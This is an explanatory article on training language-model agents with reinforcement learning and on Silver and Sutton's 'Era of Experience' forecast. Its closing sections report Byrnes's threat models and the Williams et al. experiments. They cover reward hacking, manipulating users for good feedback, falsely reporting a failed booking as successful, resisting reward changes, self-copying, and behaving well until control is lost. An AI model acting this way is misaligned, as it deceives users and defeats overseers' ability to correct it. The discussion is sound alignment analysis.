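# The Era of Experience: agents that learn from their own actions, and environments that give no verifiable reward

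## Background: how reinforcement learning trains a language-model agent

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a number scores the result, and training adjusts the system so that high scores become more frequent. For decades researchers applied the method mostly to games, robots and control problems, usually starting from a system with random settings. From about 2019 they also applied it to language models, which are neural networks already trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the commands it writes, such as a click or a database query, and feeds the results back as input. The agent's environment is whatever it acts on.

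### The loop of observation, action and reward

Reinforcement learning is usually described formally as a Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, reduces goal-directed learning to three signals: the states the agent uses to make its choices, the actions it chooses, and the rewards that define its goal. At time step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$ and the agent takes action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ and returns a reward, which is a single number.

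An online shop makes a convenient example, because Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built one for training agents. They filled it with 1.18 million real products from Amazon and paid crowd workers to write 12,087 shopping instructions. Suppose an instruction asks for a long-sleeved, machine-washable shirt in red, size large, for less than 30 dollars. The agent types a query on the search page, opens a shirt from the list of results, clicks "red", clicks "medium" by mistake, and clicks "Buy", which ends the attempt. Each page is a state, and each query or click is an action. Only the last click brings a reward:

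$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit (1 or 0)}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward for a product of the wrong kind, such as red trousers. The shirt in the example has both attributes (long sleeves, machine-washable), one of the two options and an acceptable price, so the reward is 4/5, or 0.8.

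The full record of those five steps is a trajectory. The rule that produced it is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$: the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Training changes the weights in order to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come after step $t$:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

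The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts. With $\gamma = 1$, all five actions in the shop have a return of 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the purchase still has a return of 0.8, but the opening search, four steps earlier, has a return of 0.52. A factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers who train models on single responses usually set $\gamma$ to 1 because they treat the whole response as one action.

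"Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. A web page seldom contains all of this information. The page for one shirt does not show the cheaper shirt that the agent opened a minute earlier, and WebShop never shows the agent the list of product attributes used to compute the reward. On a commercial site, stock levels and the code that processes orders are also hidden on a server. The agent therefore receives an observation $o_t = O(s_t)$, which omits part of the state, and the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as one of the main differences between training an agent and training a chatbot on single responses. The common remedy is to keep earlier pages and actions in the model's input, which restores what the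 agent has already observed but cannot supply information that the site never displayed.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes two conventions. For a model that solves a mathematics problem in one response, each token is an action. For an agent, an action is everything the model writes before the environment responds, and that action and the response together make up a step. A trajectory in an agent task commonly has between 10 and more than 100 steps, and often contains 100,000 tokens or more.

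### Demonstrations, preferences and automatic checks

Suppose someone has recorded people buying shirts successfully. Imitation learning trains the model to copy them. From $N$ pairs of a state $s_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$ in it, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, define the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as a sum with one term for each pair:

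$$L(\theta) = -\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s_1) + \log \pi_\theta(a_2 \mid s_2) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(a_N \mid s_N)\big]$$

If the expert clicked "large" and the model gave that click a probability of 0.25, the pair adds 1.39 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. The formula contains no reward, so the method works on any website where a person's actions can be recorded. The first stage of training a language model applies the same principle to text from the web, with the next token in place of the expert's action.

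A model trained only on expert demonstrations never learns what follows from a click the expert did not make. In use, it will eventually make a mistake and land on a page that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely. Researchers call this distribution shift. Good demonstrations are also expensive to collect. Yao and colleagues gathered more than 1,600 of them and trained agents with imitation and reinforcement learning. Their best agent bought a fully matching product in 28.7% of attempts, compared with 59.6% for the more skilled human workers and 9.6% for a fixed rule that pasted the instruction into the search box and bought the first result. These 2022 models were far weaker than current ones, but the limits of imitation do not depend on model size.

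Human preference is a second source of signal, and it does not require anyone to perform the task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score $r$ such that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

$$P(\text{first preferred to second}) = \sigma(r_{\text{first}} - r_{\text{second}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

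Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a 2-point lead gives 0.88. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the choice people made. Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score higher, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training method became the pattern for ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

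RLHF made chatbots pleasant to use, and it remains the main tool where quality is a matter of taste. It has two gaps as a way to train agents. First, it reduces the decision process to a single step, one prompt and one response, with no environment that changes in between. Second, the score is a prediction of what a reader would approve of, made before anyone has acted on the response. This second limitation is central to the essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton discussed in the next section. The reward model also only approximates human taste, so a policy that trains against it for long enough learns to produce responses that score well but read badly.

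In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check replaces the human reader. A scoring function returns a positive reward when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and a short program extracts its final answer and compares it with 77. For code, the check runs the model's program against test cases with known outputs. Many different programs can pass, so nobody needs to write the ideal solution beforehand. Kyars's *What is RLVR?* also includes formal validation, such as a proof checker, as a source of reward.

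OpenAI had already used similar training for its o1 model, but the turning point for this method came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers started with a base model that had only learned to predict text and gave it no demonstrations of reasoning. They rewarded it for correct final answers in mathematics, coding and logic, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work without being shown how.

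The experiment shows that a capable imitator can improve greatly without further demonstrations, but it is weak evidence about learning from nothing, because the base model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. The model it produced, R1-Zero, also mixed English and Chinese within a response and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, where no check was available. For the finished R1, DeepSeek brought back demonstrations and, for general requests, used reward models trained on preferences. It applied the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it should measure does not. For the same reason, it used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

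### How a reward changes the policy

Whatever the source of the reward, training has to turn it into new probabilities. Most methods for language models use some form of the policy gradient:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term gives the direction to move the weights so that action $a_t$ becomes more likely. The advantage $A_t$ scales this move by how much better the outcome was than a baseline, so the action becomes more likely in that state if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

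The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for each new state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. Training therefore requires many attempts and a reward for each, but no description of how the shop's website works.

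The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimates the baseline with another network, typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" of training on verifiable rewards. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is

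$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{D}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group, and $D$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. Take four attempts at buying the red shirt, with rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.32, which gives advantages of about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The update raises the probability of every action in the two better attempts and lowers the probability of every action in the two worse ones. That includes the mistaken click on "medium" in the attempt that earned 0.8, a flaw that grows more serious as tasks get longer.

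Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a large weight. If one attempt in 16 receives a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the success has an advantage of 3.87 and each failure has an advantage of −0.26. If all 16 fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Lambert reports that many developers therefore filter the problems before training, keeping only those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

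GRPO also restrains the update in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set factor in one round, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Many teams now omit the penalty when the reward comes from a reliable check, because the model is then less likely to exploit errors in the scoring.

### Verifiable and dense are separate properties

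A reward is verifiable if it is computed by a reliable check, such as a unit test, a proof checker, or a comparison with a database. A reward is sparse if it arrives rarely, often only once at the end of a task, and dense if it arrives on most steps. Verifiable and unverifiable rewards can each be sparse or dense.

| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The result of a chess game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and after every earlier move | The score in an arcade game, which changes throughout play |
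| Not verifiable | One reader's rating of a finished essay | A learned model's score for each step of a written argument |

Whether a reward is verifiable and how often it arrives are separate properties, but they are easy to confuse because they vary together in the best-known cases. Checks on mathematics usually cover only the final answer, so the reward is verifiable and sparse. Step-by-step scores are dense and usually come from a learned model, called a process reward model. The terms are also sometimes used in confusing ways. Zhang describes the reward model's score in RLHF as dense, although it arrives once per response. "Dense" there seems to mean that the score is graded instead of pass-or-fail, which is a third property. WebShop's reward, for example, is graded, verifiable and sparse.

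How dense a reward is depends partly on the designer. In one control problem, a cart has to move so that a pole hinged to it stays upright. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives two alternative rewards for this task: +1 for every time step without a failure, or −1 at each failure and 0 otherwise. Both are verifiable, and both favour keeping the pole up as long as possible.

Rewards added along the way to give an agent more feedback can train it to pursue the wrong goal, even when they are verifiable. In chess, a program can count captured pieces without error after every move, so a reward for captures would be both verifiable and dense. But an agent trained on it might learn to take pieces at the cost of losing the game, which is why the textbook advises rewarding only the win.

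## What Silver and Sutton propose

In April 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton forecast, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that AI agents would soon learn mostly from data they generate by acting, and that this would let them surpass human ability in many fields. They wrote the essay as a chapter for an MIT Press book, and it contains no new experiments. Silver led the research at Google DeepMind behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go. Sutton co-wrote the textbook cited in the previous section and won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

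### Why human data is not enough

Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people has produced systems that write poems, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, but they doubt that imitation alone can go much further. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model has already been used for training or soon will be, and that progress from human data alone is slowing. They call the slowdown demonstrable but cite no measurement of it, so this is the least supported step in their argument.

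However much text is left, a model cannot copy a theorem that nobody has proved or a material that nobody has made, because neither appears in any archive. This does not rule out producing a new proof, which may combine facts already in the archive that a system trained on them could in principle put together. But imitation gives the system no way to find out whether the combination works. That requires checking the proof or, for a material, making a sample and pulling on it until it breaks.

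Any replacement for human data must also improve as the agent does. Silver and Sutton expect a strong agent to outgrow any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data. For example, if an agent trains on a million model-written problems with a method such as GRPO, it learns nothing more from them once it solves them all. Interaction with an environment can avoid this problem, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never saw. A chess program that plays against itself, for instance, always faces an opponent of its own strength. Silver and Sutton conclude that experience, meaning the data an agent generates by interacting with its environment, will become the main source of improvement and will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data".

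Experience in this sense can include people. A dog learns entirely from experience, they point out, and humans are part of what it experiences.

### The agents they expect

Silver and Sutton expect each agent to have a stream, a continuing sequence of experience that lasts for months or years. By contrast, a typical chatbot of early 2025 carried little or nothing over from one request to the next. In their examples, a health agent would read data from a user's wearable devices, follow sleep, activity and diet over many months, and adjust its advice as trends appeared. A language tutor would track gaps in a student's knowledge for years. A science agent might look for a new material, or for ways to reduce carbon dioxide, through a long series of simulations and experiments. A single step may bring no benefit at first, or even do some harm, so the agent has to judge each step by its long-term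 effects.

These agents would act on the world directly, not only through conversation. They would take actions that people use, such as clicking through a website, and actions better suited to machines, such as running code or calling another program's interface. An agent could also use digital controls to point a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory. This part of the forecast was already coming true when the essay appeared, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each shown a prototype that operated a computer through its ordinary interface.

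Silver and Sutton propose rewards that differ sharply from those used in RLHF. In RLHF, an expert who rates a health agent's advice usually does so before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it limits performance, because an agent cannot discover a strategy that its rater undervalues. They want grounded rewards, which measure consequences, such as resting heart rate for the health agent, exam results for the tutor, and tensile strength for the agent that designs materials. A person can also supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty, rather than judging the recipe. They suggest using a neural network to select and combine these signals to fit each user's goal.

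Silver and Sutton also expect the way agents reason to change. Reasoning models think in human language, and Silver and Sutton consider it "highly unlikely" that this is the best medium for computation. They also worry that a model trained on human thought will inherit its errors. A model trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each view by testing it against the world, and an agent would have to do the same.

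One way to do so is to build a world model, which predicts the effects of the agent's actions. Before recommending a local gym or a health podcast, the health agent would predict how each suggestion might change the user's heart rate and sleep. It would use those predictions to choose between them, then correct the model using the actual measurements.

### From simulation to human data to experience

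Silver and Sutton set this forecast in a history of three eras. In the era of simulation, researchers trained reinforcement learning agents in simulators with a clear reward. The agents equalled or beat people at backgammon, Go, chess, poker, Atari games and StarCraft II. But they did not progress from closed problems, with one precisely defined reward, to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined ones.

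In the era of human data, a language model trained on a huge body of text could attempt almost any task that people had written about, and most of the field moved to that approach.

Silver and Sutton argue that in the move to language models, the field lost an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, and it found strategies that changed how people play. Developers of language models also stopped using much of the older theory. Human raters replaced value functions, which estimate the reward still to come from a given state. Knowledge from text reduced the need for exploration, in which an agent deliberately tries untested actions. Reasoning in human terms reduced the need for world models and for temporal abstraction, which lets an agent plan in large units such as "book the flight"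 instead of single clicks. Silver and Sutton expect the era of experience to revive these ideas and to combine AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge with a language model's breadth.

### AlphaProof, the main evidence

Their main example of the change is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean. A small trusted program at the core of Lean checks every step. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the checker.

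Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how the prover works in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The state is a list of what the prover may assume and what it still has to prove. An action is a tactic, a short command that moves the proof forward. Each tactic gives a reward of −1, so an unbranched proof of 12 tactics has a return of −12, and shorter proofs score higher. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the proposals in Lean and mostly explores the promising branches.

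When AlphaProof's search proves or disproves a statement, the network trains on the successful steps and not on failed attempts, so in effect it imitates its own verified successes. A scheduler prioritises problems that are new to the agent or that it solves only some of the time, which keeps the training data near the limit of its ability.

AlphaProof performed well ahead of rival systems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants had solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Contestants had nine hours for all six problems, whereas AlphaProof needed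 two to three days for each of the three it solved. Experts had first translated the problems into Lean by hand.

On a test set from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, AlphaProof proved 27.9% of problems with about two minutes of search on one chip, while the best rival proved 5.3%. AlphaProof reached 56.1% when it also trained on variants of each problem, which took about 500 chip-days per problem.

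The essay's two figures leave out much of what people contributed. Hubert and colleagues first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 single steps from human-written Lean proofs. Those steps also made up a tenth of the training data during the main reinforcement learning phase. A prover, unlike a chess program, needs a supply of problems, and people provided most of them. A version of Google's Gemini language model translated about a million human-written problems into some 80 million formal statements. Because these are statements rather than proofs, the number does not confirm the essay's figure of a hundred million.

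Lean was also an unusually favourable environment. It accepts only valid proofs, so AlphaProof could not earn a reward for a persuasive but invalid one. Even a badly translated problem was useful, because it was still a precise statement that the agent could try to prove or refute. The search could save a position, try one tactic, then go back and try another, and many attempts could run at once. Hubert and colleagues liken the task to a single-player game "in a perfectly simulated environment".

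A health agent has none of these advantages. It cannot put the same person on two diets in the same month and keep the better result, and if it misunderstands the user's goal, it gives bad advice rather than getting useful practice. AlphaProof fits Silver and Sutton's description of the era of simulation, since proving a given statement in Lean is a closed problem with one precisely defined reward. It is strong evidence that an agent can go far beyond human examples when the checker is perfect, but little evidence that the same approach works where rewards are vague, as Silver and Sutton forecast it will.

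### How the forecast has fared in mathematics

When Hubert and colleagues published their paper in November 2025, AlphaProof had succeeded mainly in competition mathematics at advanced school and undergraduate level, and its results varied widely by subject. On past Olympiad problems outside geometry, with extra training on variants of each problem, it solved 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. Competition problems draw on a fixed set of known concepts, while research mathematics also adds new ones. Hubert and colleagues regarded the move to research mathematics as a considerable next step.

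The forecast has two parts, and mathematics provides stronger evidence for the first, which is that AI will produce knowledge that no human text contains. A correct AI-written proof of a previously unproved theorem directly confirms this.

A new proof is much weaker evidence for the other part of the claim, that experience will be the cause. A machine-checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, but not how the prover learned to prove it. Unless the developer publishes how it trained the model, outsiders cannot tell how much of the ability came from practice and how much from the mathematics in human text.

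It is also unclear what would count as the new era. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, reads the essay as being about future systems in which reinforcement learning is far more central than in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. On that reading, better reasoning models would not be enough to fulfil the forecast. Mathematics is also the easiest case for the forecast, because Lean can check proofs. The health agent and the language tutor have no comparable checker, and sleep data can only be collected in real time.

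### Whether to start from a language model

The essay allowed for models that begin with human text. Silver and Sutton wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation, and they praised AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1, which began that way. In 2026 both men were less open to this approach.

Silver left DeepMind and founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build what he calls a superlearner. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) described a system that would discover knowledge and skills without relying on human data. The seed round was Europe's largest ever and valued the company at $5.1 billion. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of the investors, Huang and Lin, summed up the method as "No pre-training." In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds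 six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that four of the six new "cofounders" had worked with Silver at DeepMind. The money and the hires show that serious people believe in the idea, but they are not evidence that it works. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company had no product when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power in June.

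Silver gave his reasons in a WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. He compared human data to a fossil fuel that has provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. In his thought experiment, a language model is released into a society that believes the Earth is flat. If the model cannot interact with the world, it will go on believing this, however much it improves its own code. This conclusion depends on the lack of interaction, because a language model that could send out ships and measure shadows would have the same evidence as any other agent. The example is a good argument for giving a model experience, but it does not show that the model should begin without human text.

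Sutton objects that language models have no goals. He spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, and Jin Yezi covered the talk for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *强化学习之父* (2026). Sutton called current AI very useful, but said that it mainly passes on human knowledge and cannot discover new knowledge by itself. He argued that without a reward, a model cannot judge whether its behaviour is good or check whether its beliefs are true.

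That describes a model trained only to predict text, but not one that developers then train with verifiable rewards, as DeepSeek did with R1. AlphaProof, built on a pretrained language model, found proofs for Olympiad problems that were new to it. This counts against the claim that such systems cannot discover anything by themselves, although Sutton could reply that the discovery came from the reinforcement learning and not from the text.

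Sutton still sees some value in language models. He estimates that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast page about the founders of a new company, Oak Lab. In an interview with Jin, *对话强化学习之父萨顿* (2026), he said he was somewhat disappointed by eight years of focus on human data, but that the arrival of agents had reopened the route through experience.

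Nearly everyone in this dispute, then, wants reinforcement learning. They disagree about what should come before it. The practical case for starting with text is that an agent has to succeed occasionally before rewards can teach it anything. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

DeepSeek's R1-Zero began with an accuracy of 15.6% on its competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, about 93% of its groups of attempts would contain a correct answer. A network with random settings would write gibberish. Even if one in a million of its attempts were correct, only about one group in 60,000 would contain anything to learn from.

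AlphaZero avoided this difficulty because it learned games by playing against itself, and even random play produced some wins and losses, so it received useful rewards from the beginning. Most tasks outside games have no such opponent. Silver also worked on AlphaProof, which Sutton cited in his July talk as support for learning from experience, but AlphaProof needed human text before its reinforcement learning began.

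So far the evidence favours starting from a pretrained model wherever the task involves language or existing knowledge. The argument against pretraining is that, in the long run, human text may leave a model with mistaken assumptions that later experience fails to remove. This is plausible, and the natural test would be a system that learned broad skills from scratch, but Ineffable Intelligence has yet to show one.

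Sutton does not expect quick success, although the essay called the transition to the era of experience "imminent". In July 2026, he gave a 10% chance that people will deeply understand intelligence by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, as Jin reported in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (2026).

### Risks, and the slowness of physical experiments

Silver and Sutton discuss the dangers of their programme. People could lose their jobs to automation. An agent that pursues a goal for months gives people fewer chances to step in than a chatbot that waits for each request, so it would need a higher standard of trust. Agents that move away from human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret.

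However, Silver and Sutton also see some possible safety benefits. They suggest that the time needed for real-world testing may act as a natural brake on AI self-improvement, since even a drug designed by AI needs trials on real patients. But this brake works only where learning requires the physical world. AlphaProof, which needed no physical trials, proved or refuted millions of statements over a period of weeks. An agent that works on AI software can also run its experiments on computers, limited mainly by computing power and the length of training runs. The brake would therefore be strong in medicine but weak in AI research, the field that matters most to their argument about self-improvement.

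They also expect an agent that learns from experience to cope better when conditions change, such as by working around broken hardware. The same skill could help it get around a restriction that someone imposed on purpose. Their main safeguard is correction. The agent could change its behaviour when it noticed that people were worried or distressed, and the reward itself could change over time. In the familiar example of an AI that maximises paperclip production, they say signs of human concern would alter its reward before it used up the Earth's resources.

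Silver and Sutton concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, and the Alignment Forum reply treats the matter as an unsolved technical problem. Correction by trial and error works only if people notice the fault in time and the agent still responds to their concern once it has become very good at pursuing the faulty reward.

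## Rewards taken from measured outcomes and user reports

Silver and Sutton argue that the world is already full of rewards, because an agent that can read sensors, accounts and web pages has plenty of consequences to learn from. The grounded signals they list include profit, error rates, exam results, energy consumption and "likes".

### Rating the recipe and tasting the cake

Suppose an agent writes cake recipes and a pastry expert rates them on paper. The expert gives a plain sponge 7 out of 10 and a chocolate cake with beetroot 4. People who ate the two cakes would have given them 7 and 9. Training on the expert's ratings makes the beetroot recipe less likely, and more ratings of the same kind will not bring it back, because nobody has tasted anything. If $\hat q(a)$ is the expert's rating of action $a$ and $q(a)$ is how well it turns out, the agent settles on the action with the highest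 $\hat q$ and loses

$$\max_a q(a) - q\big(\arg\max_a \hat q(a)\big) = 9 - 7 = 2$$

Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, so their ratings can take an agent past their own ability, but only up to the limit of what they can recognise.

Reports from people who eat the cake capture what the expert misses, but someone has to bake it first, and with a medicine, a bad trial can injure the patient. Enjoying a cake also doesn't show someone what eating one every day would do. A grounded reward is therefore no more reliable than the measurement it comes from, and it leaves out effects that appear later or that the measurement doesn't cover.

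### A reward that adapts to the user

An agent that pursues only profit, for example, is no use to someone who wants to sleep better, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that fits the reward to the user's goal. It takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs one number. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust the network. Silver and Sutton also mention an argument that a single signal, pursued well enough, could produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal in a complex world demands many skills.

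They call this a bi-level optimisation and describe it only in words. In symbols, let $g$ be the user's goal, $x_t$ the measurements and messages at step $t$, and $R_\phi$ the reward network with weights $\phi$. The inner level trains the agent on the current reward:

$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\big], \qquad r_t = R_\phi(g, x_t)$$

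The outer level looks for the reward whose agent leaves the user most satisfied, where $U$ is the satisfaction that the user reports:

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\big[U\big]$$

This approach is attractive because the two levels need very different amounts of human effort. A wristband that records heart rate once a minute produces about 43,000 readings a month, while the user might fill in one satisfaction report. A full solution would train a new agent for every candidate $\phi$, which would take longer than any user could wait, so a practical version would have to adjust both levels as it ran. The essay gives no algorithm for this.

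In the essay's example, a user types "help me learn Spanish" and the network returns exam results as the reward. Suppose the exam covers only reading and grammar, and the agent can fill 40 hours of lessons with either conversation or past papers. Conversation would raise the score from 50 to 62 and the share of everyday speech that the user understands from 20% to 60%. Past papers would raise the score to 78, because questions recur from year to year, but leave comprehension at 20%. The inner level therefore chooses past papers, and the user's Spanish hardly improves.

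Then the user goes to Madrid, cannot follow the waiter and reports a satisfaction of 2 out of 10. In response, the outer level weights the exam and a comprehension test equally. Conversation now earns $0.5 \times 62 + 0.5 \times 60 = 61$ and past papers earn $0.5 \times 78 + 0.5 \times 20 = 49$, so the agent switches from past papers to conversation. Silver and Sutton have this correction in mind, but it depends on the user taking the trip. A user who stayed at home, pleased with the certificate, might have reported 9 out of 10, and the outer level would have reinforced the wrong reward.

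### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025) gives the fullest criticism of this scheme in his Alignment Forum reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents, but denies that anyone knows how to write a reward that would make a very capable agent care about people.

Byrnes first argues that an agent could improve the measurements in ways the user wouldn't want. An agent rewarded for steps on a tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or force them to exercise endlessly. An agent with five years to raise a Spanish exam score could bribe the examiner. It could also start by earning or stealing as much money as possible, since money helps with almost any goal.

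Byrnes does not think that the outer level, where user feedback adjusts the reward, solves the problem. If the reward network can put different weights on 100 measurements, user feedback guides a search through a space of 100 dimensions. But if a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every combination of weights, the search cannot find a safe one. Byrnes calls this space a "100-dimensional snake pit". Silver and Sutton add in a footnote that the user's feedback could instead be the single overall reward. Byrnes replies that the agent could then score higher by forcing or manipulating the user into giving good feedback.

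Even a well-chosen reward might not produce the intended motives. An agent of this type picks its plans with a learned value function, whose estimates become unreliable in situations unlike those it trained on, and inventive plans lead to such situations. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug that would be rewarding, or who take a medicine that blocks its effect. They act on their existing values and even alter their own reward to protect those values. An agent that did the same might resist changes to its reward. Training can correct a bad estimate after the agent has tried a plan, but that is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer.

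Developers currently deal with such faults by watching what an agent does, switching it off, editing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this loop to keep working, and to make money, for quite a while. It fails when an agent plans well enough to foresee the intervention and prepare for it, because the agent would then behave well until nobody could stop it.

Byrnes expects an agent trained mainly by reward to be this indifferent to people because it learns facts about how they behave without taking on their habits. Current chatbots, he argues, pick up human habits, including kindness, by imitating human text. If a reward-trained agent watches a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing is a way to get ice cream, but it doesn't come to want to respect queues.

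The objection is strongest for the agents Silver now wants to build, which would start without human text. Byrnes accepts that it is weaker for an agent built on a language model, although he expects more reinforcement learning to gradually remove the habits the model learned from human text. The claim that every combination of signals is dangerous also rests on examples, most of which involve an agent that can coerce or deceive. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a follow-up from June 2025, Byrnes predicts that reward hacking will become widespread again because reward functions are "written in code, not in natural language". A judge model, which reads the record of an attempt and decides whether it succeeded, would let developers state the goal in ordinary language, but the agent could exploit the judge's errors instead.

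### What correction assumes

The essay had already offered a partial answer, the trial-and-error correction described in the previous section. Silver defended the idea in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, but added that he did not claim to have the answers.

This works only if people notice the error. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, set up a case where users could not. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users who asked it to book tickets. The booking tool returned an error that the users could not see, and users tended to give poor feedback when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded.

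In another of their experiments, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot for advice, and only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average satisfaction would not reveal this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no deterioration either. Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be exploitable, so the experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens with real users. They do show that an agent can learn to hide its errors without a long-term plan, because hiding them earns better feedback.

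Correction also requires the damage to be reversible. A developer can restore an earlier version of a model within a day, but cannot return the savings that a user lost by following its advice. The agent must also not resist correction, and Byrnes disputes the assumption that it won't. No experiment on current systems can settle whether a far more capable agent would resist.

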